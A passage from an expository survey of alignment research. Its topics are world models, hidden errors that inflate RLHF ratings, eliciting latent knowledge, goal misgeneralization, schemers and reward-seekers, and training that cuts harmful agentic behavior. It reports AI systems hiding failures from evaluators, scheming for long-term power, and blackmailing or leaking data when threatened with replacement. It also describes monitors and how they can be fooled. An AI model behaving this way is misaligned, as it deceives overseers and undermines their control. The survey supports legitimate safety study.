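To test planning directly, He and colleagues let the agents search their models without guidance from the learned policy. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than a search with the true dynamics. MuZero normally avoids this problem because its learned policy steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The results don't necessarily apply to methods with additional training objectives. But they show that training a model for value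 equivalence doesn't guarantee value equivalence, and that an agent can play well even when its model lacks it. An overseer who uses such a model to predict the results of actions the agent never takes is relying on it where it is least accurate.

### Simulated worlds that an agent can't tell apart

Developers also build world models to test agents before deployment. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how much of the real world such a simulation needs to include. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer and can't tell they aren't real.

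Rosas and colleagues describe an agent's contact with the world as an *interface*, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The outcomes are what the agent observes, which may include its rewards. If two simulations generate the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent. A developer can therefore pick whichever of the equivalent simulations suits the purpose of the test.

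If the waste robot observes only the tank's gauge and its pay, a simulation with a river and one without it can have the same interface. The robot will then choose each action with the same probability in both, so the smaller simulation is enough to predict what the robot will do, but not what will happen to the river. Giving the robot a camera that shows the water would change the interface, and the two simulations would no longer be equivalent.

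A developer can shrink a simulation by merging bisimilar states, which here means states that give the same joint probability of each outcome and next class of states, for every action. Matching the outcome and next-class probabilities separately isn't enough. Suppose a light comes on half the time in each of two pump states, and each state leads to a leak half the time. In one state, the light comes on exactly when a leak will follow, and in the other, exactly when it won't. The light reliably predicts leaks in each state, but merging the states would make it useless for that.

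Another method starts from the agent's history, the full record of its actions and outcomes. It merges two histories if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes, whatever the agent does next. The resulting model is called the ε-transducer. In an example adapted from Rosas and colleagues, a robot draws cards from a shuffled deck of seven red and six black cards, but sees only their colors. It can reshuffle all the cards at any time. The deck has about 6.2 billion possible orders, but the robot needs only the numbers of red and black cards drawn since the last shuffle to predict future colors. The ε-transducer therefore has 8 × 7 = 56 states.

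Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. They prove that merging all bisimilar states of any predictive model produces the ε-transducer. The ε-transducer is therefore the smallest predictive model of its interface, and it contains everything an agent could learn about the future through that interface.

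### Smaller models that are harder to interpret

Some models are even smaller. Bisimulation merges states only if their predictions are identical, so it can't remove a state whose predictions are a combination of those of other states. Suppose an agent can set two hidden lamps to any combination of on and off, then check one of them, after which both turn off. All four combinations give different predictions, so none of them merge. If we describe each combination by the probability that each lamp is on, then

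(1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1) − (0,0).

A model with only the three states on the right can therefore predict what happens when both lamps are on by giving those states weights of 1, 1 and −1. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, but no simulator can place the lamps in a state with probability −1.

Models that allow negative weights can always be reduced to the smallest possible size, and Rosas and colleagues describe practical algorithms for doing so. But a developer can't generate a typical sequence of states from such a model or say what its state means. Rosas and colleagues conclude that compactness and interpretability conflict, and that no single model is best for every purpose.

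The ε-transducer is easier to interpret because each of its states summarizes what an agent could know. But it describes the agent's information, not the world. For example, the state "three red and two black cards drawn" doesn't identify the individual cards.

### Tracing a bad outcome to its cause

Suppose dead fish appear downstream from the factory and an investigator looks for the cause. In the merged model, the tank was full, the robot hauled or dumped, and then the tank was empty. The robot's log may show that it dumped, but the model contains no connection between dumping and the river. A model that keeps only what predicts future outcomes can lose causes whenever different pasts lead to the same predicted future.

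Rosas and colleagues look for causes by studying *reversible* models, which can generate the same interface from the last step to the first. A model is reversible only if the next state and the action that led to it give as much information about the previous state as the entire sequence of actions would. Many models fail this condition. In the original version of their card example, where the robot can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the bottom, no reversible model exists. If the robot can only move cards between the top and the bottom, the model is reversible.

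Even when a model isn't reversible, an investigator can use later evidence to update the probabilities of earlier states. Suppose the hose that fills the truck had a 10% chance of being cracked at the start of the day. A cracked hose spills half of all loads into the river, and a sound one spills 2%. If the first load spills, the probability that the hose was already cracked is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 74%.

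Rosas and colleagues suggest using such calculations to identify dangerous starting conditions. The calculation requires a model that includes both the hose and the spill. A model built only from the tank's gauge and the robot's reward would leave the probability at 10%.

### Recovering a world model from competent behavior

The waste robot can do its job perfectly without distinguishing the truck from the river, but it would need to tell them apart if it had to be good at many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the behavior of a sufficiently versatile agent reveals the probabilities that govern its environment.

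Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get a load into the truck, then wait for the tank to refill", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n if its probability of achieving each of them is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

An observer can learn the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose the waste robot can choose between two goals for its next ten hauling attempts: at most k succeed, or more than k succeed. Its first action commits it to one goal. Since each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of more than seven successes is 68%, and the chance of more than eight is 38%. A perfectly competent robot will therefore choose "more than k" when k is 7 and "at most k" when k is 8. The observer sees the switch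 and estimates the probability of success as 8/10.

Richens and colleagues prove that their estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P = 0.001, the bound for n = 101 is about 0.005, roughly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

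More varied goals rule out more world models, just as extra functions do in value equivalence. A robot that can't distinguish the truck from the river will fail either at "get the waste into the truck" or at "get the waste into the river", so competence at both shows that it can. Richens and colleagues also prove that the goals must require planning over more than one step, because the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals gives no information about the transition probabilities.

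The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed dynamics, and that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage such as the extinction of a fish species. Richens and colleagues ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

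A recovered model may still not identify causes. If the oxygen level and the number of fish change in the same step, the transition probabilities generally don't show which affects the other. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, as long as their failure rate is below one half. But the goals in the proof still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. A robot that sees only the tank's gauge could achieve every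 goal about the gauge, and an observer would learn nothing about the river from its behavior.

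## Situations the evaluator cannot tell apart

The waste robot's world model merges a clean river with a polluted one because its reward doesn't depend on the difference. People who rate an AI system's work also merge situations when they see only part of what happened. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to install software and then checks the log. If the log shows no errors, the installation may have succeeded, or it may have failed and the agent discarded the error messages.

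Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what reinforcement learning from human feedback does in such cases. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s|o), the probability that the sequence of events s produced it. The evaluator then rates the observation by its expected return:

rating(o) = Σ B(s|o) × G(s), summed over all sequences s.

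The evaluator knows exactly how good each sequence is, so only the belief can be wrong. The evaluator compares two observations using the noisy formula from reward learning, with ratings in place of returns. A standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it wrongly treats the ratings as true returns and trains the agent to maximize them.

### Two agents and a clean log

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The evaluator believes that a clean log means a 0.9 probability of success and that a visible error means failure. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time and shows its errors. Agent B succeeds 50% of the time, and its log is always clean.

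| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True average return | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average rating | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Average underestimate | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

The feedback favors B, and more feedback of the same kind would give the same result. If the evaluator knew how each agent behaves, they would treat A's clean logs as certain successes and B's as having a 50% chance of success. Their average ratings would then be correct, at 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and the environment would always get the averages right, but they call this unrealistic.

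Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimate and the average rating are both higher than the reference policy's.
- *Overjustification* means that the average underestimate and the true return are both lower.

Compared with A, agent B meets both definitions. B doesn't explain its work any better than A does, and it counts as overjustifying only because it has fewer successes for the evaluator to underrate. The word "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here either, since the ratings would be the same if a bug had hidden B's errors.

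Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could summarize the past week in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan. To see the problem in numbers, suppose the evaluator is more skeptical and believes a clean log means success only half the time. Agent A's average rating falls to 0.35. Agent C also succeeds 70% of the time, but proves each success with a long report, and the effort of reading it reduces the value of the success from 1 to 0.9. C's true return and its rating are both 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the evaluator rates C above A even though A is the better agent.

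At least one of the two failures must occur whenever the ratings and the true returns pick out different policies as best, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The proof uses the fact that

average rating = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy has a lower true return than the best policy but gets a higher rating, the evaluator must be overestimating its return more, or underestimating it less, than the best policy's. The first is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification.

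Lang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated installation tasks. In one, the agent could hide error messages, and it stopped doing so once the evaluator's suspicion of empty logs reached exactly the level the theory predicted.

### Differences that feedback can't reveal

An algorithm that knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct for some of these errors. But even with exact knowledge of the beliefs and unlimited feedback, it may not be able to recover the true returns. Let x be the value of a success and y the value of a hidden failure, and let a visible failure be worth 0. The rating of a clean log shows only that

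0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9.

The true values, x = 1 and y = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0 and y = 9. An agent trained on the second pair would try to fail every time and hide it.

More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons can't distinguish a return function G from G + D + c, where c is any constant and D meets two conditions. D must be the return function of some reward function on states, and its average under the evaluator's belief must be zero for every observation. In the example, D is −1 for a success and +9 for a hidden failure, so its average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. Adding D resembles redistribution, with the evaluator's beliefs in place of the transition probabilities. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best.

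The second condition sometimes rules out every D except zero, as in one of the installation tasks. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of them, and the standard one in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting left the returns ambiguous.

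### Modeling what the evaluator believes

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks each of several features is present. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the algorithm is given their belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping.

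Lang and Forré also give a condition under which ratings determine the true values. In the log example, the features are "success" and "hidden failure", and the evaluator's belief about a clean log is (0.9, 0.1). Suppose they also rate logs from an older tool that often loses error messages, so their belief about its clean logs is (0.6, 0.4) and their rating is 0.6. A run that is certainly a hidden failure has the features (0, 1), and

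(0, 1) = 3 × (0.6, 0.4) − 2 × (0.9, 0.1).

The value of a hidden failure is therefore 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.9 = 0, although the evaluator never knowingly saw one. The same method gives a value of 1 for a success. In general, the ratings are enough to determine the value of every possible run if each run's features can be written as a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations they rated. This is impossible with only the first tool, because no multiple of (0.9, 0.1) equals (0, 1).

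The calculation depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs. If their real belief about the first log were (0.95, 0.05), they would rate it 0.95, and an algorithm that assumed (0.9, 0.1) would value a hidden failure at −0.1. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, as long as knowing the exact beliefs would leave no ambiguity.

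Lang and Forré show that a substitute belief model also works if it meets the condition above and can express every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks because researchers must list the possible beliefs by hand. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of the agent's work and flag deception. A fixed verifier checks the flags, and the agent loses reward for each one confirmed. If agent B lost more than 0.54 for every hidden failure, its average score would fall from 0.90 to below A's 0.63. In role-playing tasks with small language models, this method reduced deception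 26% more than the best alternative. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

A monitor that reads every command can detect one that discards error messages. But a complete record may not be enough if nobody can follow what the commands do. In that case, people would have to ask the AI system what happened.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the forecast videos, and the system picks a plan whose video looks good. Some videos look good because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. To forecast those videos correctly, the predictor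 must somehow represent the tampering.

People could therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues consider two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* expresses the information in the predictor's internal state in human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would conclude.

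| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Someone visibly steals it | "No" | "No" |
| Someone steals it, and no person could detect the tampering | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only the first two situations, where the reporters have the same error. If people make predictable mistakes in 1% of their labels, the human simulator does better, because it can match every label while the direct translator matches 99%.

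*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It calls an answer honest if it reports what the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally imitates the evaluator and is therefore dishonest. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce an imitator. This second theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favor any system over others that perform equally well. It shows that feedback on behavior can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often dishonesty would result. A solution therefore needs either data on which the two reporters give different answers or some reason why training would favor the direct translator.

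### Remedies and their counterexamples

To improve the data, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case, so that the labels cover thefts other people would miss. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of would get them right, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could then imitate a human with the best assistance, and that the predictor may learn facts far more easily than assistants can explain them.

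The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* summarize a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals. Some entrants suggested training the reporter on increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. But the reporter might learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than the best one in the data. Tagging each answer with the evaluator's level doesn't solve this, because there is no training data for a level that no real evaluator has reached. The same objection applies to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains a language model on several levels of oversight quality and then asks it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

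The other route is to penalize features that the human simulator is likely to have. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to each of these penalties:

| What training penalizes | Why this might favor the direct translator | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's concepts are so foreign that translating them is more complex still |
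| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Predicting people's answers is easy |
| Use of late stages in the predictor's computation | The simulator has to wait for the finished video | The predictor knows what people will believe before it knows what is true |
| Inconsistent answers about similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could detect it | The simulator finds a cheap way to pass every check that people can make |

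For the third penalty, a robber might first rig the camera to always show the diamond and only later try to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can answer "yes" immediately, while the direct translator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the theft happens.

ARC rejects a remedy as soon as someone describes one plausible predictor for which it fails. It chose this standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working on more capable ones. The counterexamples therefore don't show that the remedies would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues considered the penalties on computing time and inconsistency worth pursuing.

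### Where the problem stands

Some experiments suggest that models contain knowledge that their answers don't express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a study that recovered information about truth, without labels, from a simple linear readout of a network's internal state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested methods for uncovering secrets in three families of models trained to keep them. Methods that examined the models' internals and methods that used only their outputs both helped auditors find the secrets. The researchers could check the answers because they had planted the secrets, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check against for tampering that no person can detect.

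The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on explaining how neural networks produce their behavior. ARC hopes to use these explanations to detect when an output looks good for an unusual reason, such as when a forecast shows the diamond only because a screen covers the camera. Its 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this idea as "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has yet stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited length must cover a model's hidden scheming, which doesn't affect its performance in training, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect that performance either. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the center's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers'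 work obsolete.

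## Policies that agree on the training data

The direct translator and the human simulator are policies that give the same answers throughout training. They disagree only when someone tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect. Other trained systems have the same problem, because training doesn't cover every situation.

Let D(s) be the frequency of situation s in training. Two policies π₁ and π₂ agree on the training distribution if

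π₁(a|s) = π₂(a|s) for every action a and every situation s with D(s) > 0.

They are equal on all inputs if this holds for every situation, including those with D(s) = 0. This second condition can be much stronger than the first. If a system will meet 20 situations that never occur in training, with ten possible actions in each, there are 10²⁰ ways to choose its actions in those situations, and all of them fit the training data.

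If two policies disagree a fraction ε of the time in training, and no situation becomes more than k times as common afterward, they will disagree at most kε of the time later. The same bound applies to a reward model's error. But if a situation that never occurs in training can occur later, no k is large enough, so the bound doesn't apply.

Training usually depends on a policy's actions only through the reward, or through the loss, which measures how badly a system's outputs fit the examples. Policies that act differently but score the same are therefore equivalent in training too. Which of them a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a particular network and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others.

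### The agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the right end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right end" required the same actions. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still navigated the level skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

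In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage.

A few training examples that distinguish the two goals can help a lot. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level. The agent learned to go for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. The training data didn't determine what it would do in those places, but always running to the end fit the data less well than going for the coin.

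Data that contradict the wrong goal don't always remove it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether color or shape mattered, so the preference for color must have come from its inductive bias. Whether that preference is a mistake depends on what the developers wanted, which their reward function didn't specify.

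### Motives that earn the same reward

The CoinRun agent doesn't know that it is in training. A more capable system might know, which adds further policies to the class. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* analyzes them with the *behavioral selection model*, an account of how training shapes an AI system's motives. The account has five steps:

1. A system's actions come from many computations inside it, some of which are active only in certain contexts. One of them might make a cleaning robot reach out when it sees trash. A computation's influence is how much the system's behavior would change without it.
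2. Training changes this influence according to the results. When an action earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it.
3. A computation therefore gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it.
4. Some computations work like motives. They favor whichever actions they predict will bring about some outcome. Such a motive does well in training if pursuing the outcome also earns reward.
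5. Very different motives can do equally well.

A "motive" here is a way to predict what a system will do in different situations. It need not correspond to a separate part of the network.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes three families of motives that can all produce the behavior that training selects most strongly:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to gain influence through training, or wants something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
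- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only by having influence later, such as long-term power. It earns reward in order to keep that influence.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a rater, that together earn the maximum reward in training.

Suppose a coding assistant is scored on ten tests, one of which is faulty and expects a wrong answer. A program that gives the wrong answer in just that case passes all ten, so a capable system from any of the three families would submit it. An assistant that only wanted to write correct code would pass nine, so the motive the developers intended does not earn the highest reward.

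The other motives, which are indistinguishable on the coding task, differ elsewhere:

| Motive | Tests passed in training | Offer of high reward for misbehaving, which would prevent deployment | Chance to gain lasting power after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | 9 | Declines | Declines |
| Get reward | 10 | Accepts | Accepts if it increases reward |
| Gain long-term power | 10 | Declines | Accepts |
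| Kludge | 10 | Depends on the motives | Depends on the motives |

Redwood Research calls the offer in the third column an honest test, because the developers really would give the reward. If the system believes them, the test can expose a reward-seeker. But the schemer declines because it wants to be in use later, which is also why it worked hard in training. Redwood Research warns that training away the motives that such tests reveal could leave motives that are harder to notice.

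Whether a motive belongs to the class also depends on what the system can do. An assistant might want to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If it can do so only by passing tests, this motive does as well in training as wanting the reward itself. Once it learns to edit the log directly, it earns less real reward, and training selects against the motive.

Some differences within a family may matter for safety as well. One kind of reward-seeker cares about the total reward for a whole task, and another cares only about the return that follows its current action. If the only reward is 1 point at the end of a five-step task, with no discounting, the return is 1 at every step, so both kinds behave identically. Redwood Research suggests the second kind might be safer, because seizing power with a single action would be nearly impossible.

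When several motives earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one the system ends up with. Under the behavioral selection model, that depends on other influences, such as which motives are simplest for the network to represent, which need the least computation, and what the system learned before reinforcement learning began.

### Objections to the behavioral selection model

Schemers may not be in the class, because they have to do extra reasoning. A schemer has to figure out that earning reward now serves a distant goal, and it has to keep looking for a chance to act on that goal. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that this extra reasoning might reduce performance in training. If it made the coding assistant run out of time on even one test, the schemer would score lower than a fitness-seeker. Developers might be able to increase this disadvantage by putting systems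 under more time pressure. Redwood Research adds that if training never uses the machinery for pursuing a distant goal, that machinery might degrade and leave an ordinary fitness-seeker.

The main argument for expecting scheming is that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to scheme, while far fewer other goals lead to good performance in training. But the number of scheming goals matters only if training is reasonably likely to produce each one. Suppose there are 10,000 scheming goals and one reward-seeking goal, and that training is a million times as likely to produce the reward-seeking goal as any particular scheming goal. The chance of a schemer is then 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. Nobody knows the real ratio. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation, and learns by standard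 methods.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a system might reflect on what it wants and change its goals, or pick up goals from notes that other copies leave in a shared memory. Culture shapes people's goals a lot, as does evolution, and it could similarly shape the goals of AI systems that learn during deployment. If these systems get most of their goals this way, knowing what training selected will be of limited use.

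Even within training, the order of events can matter. If a system gets caught cheating early, it might never try a subtler form that would have gone unpunished. The system then never reaches the highest-scoring behavior, and its motives depend on the path that training took.

Finally, a fitness-seeker might behave the same way after deployment as before, because it can't rule out that it is still in training or because developers do continue to train it. For everyday tasks, treating this system as equivalent to one with the intended motive could then be harmless if the reward matches what the developers want. Redwood Research considers such behavior plausible but notes that an ideal reward-seeker would still take control of its own reward if it could. The danger also depends on what the system counts as a single task. It has little time to seize power if the task is to write one small piece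 of code, but much more if it treats its whole deployment as one task.

### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

To test what determines which policy in the class a model learns, researchers can keep the training data the same and vary something else. Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a vast amount of text and then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between these two, in which they trained the model on synthetic documents about its *spec*, a description of how it should behave and why.

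They tested whether the documents affect what a model learns from ambiguous examples by fine-tuning models on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B first read documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another read documents that explained them by support for America. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning.

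The first model later preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times and found the same pattern. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed weaker effects.

This result doesn't quite show that the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese examples. The documents could make a model more pro-American by themselves, and the fine-tuning could have a separate effect. To separate these possibilities, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated

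interaction = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T measures how strongly a model shows the trait. For instance, suppose T is 0.30 with neither, 0.50 with the documents and 0.35 with the cheese examples. If the two effects simply add up, T is 0.55 with both, and the interaction is zero. If T is 0.70 with both, the interaction is 0.15, which means that the documents changed what the examples taught.

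Baines and colleagues reproduced the experiment as closely as they could with six models and two traits. Of the twelve interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The interaction was 0.16 for the pro-American trait in their Llama model and 0.20 for affordability in Mistral's Nemo, but neither model had an interaction for the other trait. They ran each condition only once. Documents can influence which policy a model learns from ambiguous data, but this effect is inconsistent in small models.

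Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and it has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations, with no tools and no such temptation. The rates of harmful action were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
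|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Reading the documents first reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of examples. But with the largest sets of examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

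### Good actions with and without reasons

Training examples can also include the reasons for an action. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The model misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

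Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses to similar scenarios. The assistant resisted the temptation in all of these responses, but the misbehavior rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to consider ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but it was more likely to explain its values instead of just doing its task. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when they cut every data set to 8,000 responses.

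Many different policies can produce the same good action. An assistant might not sabotage a rival because sabotage is wrong, or because it never noticed the opportunity. If the training example also includes the ethical reason, a policy that overlooks the opportunity fits less well, because it would not produce that text. A model could still learn to write ethical explanations without acting on them, so a drop in harmful actions is more informative about what it learned than the explanations are.

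The model also learned from examples in which it faced no temptation itself. Kutasov and colleagues created conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, reducing the misbehavior rate to about 1%. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

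The two data sets led to similar scores on the three scenarios, but the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test, and it almost never committed blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator who looked only at the blackmail rate would have treated these two models as equivalent.

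Li and colleagues found that reasons also help when they appear in the documents. They started with a spec of five rules and lengthened it either by explaining the values behind the rules or by adding more detailed rules. Both versions reduced harmful behavior. With the short spec, models sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, while the detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

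### Narrow and general ways to fit harmful examples

Training sometimes favors a much worse policy than the developers might have expected. A language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can start to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a survey registered before the result came out, experts failed to predict it.

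A model trained on bad medical advice could fit that data in at least two ways. It could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice on any subject. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that models can represent both solutions and investigates why training tends to produce the general one.

In earlier experiments by the same team, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice about other subjects didn't produce the narrow solution, because with enough of it to prevent general harm, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers succeeded only when they added a direct penalty for changing the model's answers to non-medical questions. The model then gave bad medical advice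 up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general test questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the general solution.

The paper identifies three advantages of the general solution. It has lower loss on the training examples, its loss rises less when random noise disturbs what the model has learned, and it has a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. The two solutions are therefore not exactly equivalent on the training data, and the small difference favors the general one, which is more harmful.

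One possible explanation, which the team proposed but hadn't tested, is that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions and pays heavily for occasional mistakes. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the response in the training data. Suppose the general solution always gives it a probability of 0.8. Its loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Suppose the narrow solution gives it 0.9 in 98% of cases, but fails to recognize the question as medical in the other 2% and gives it only 0.001. Its average loss is

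0.98 × 0.11 + 0.02 × 6.91 ≈ 0.24.

The narrow solution gives the right response a higher probability on average, 0.88 instead of 0.80, but it still has the higher loss.

Other results support the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on the same narrow data to look for a better-behaved model, but found no strong examples with a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, when it had read only the test questions, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The outcome therefore depends partly on the starting model.

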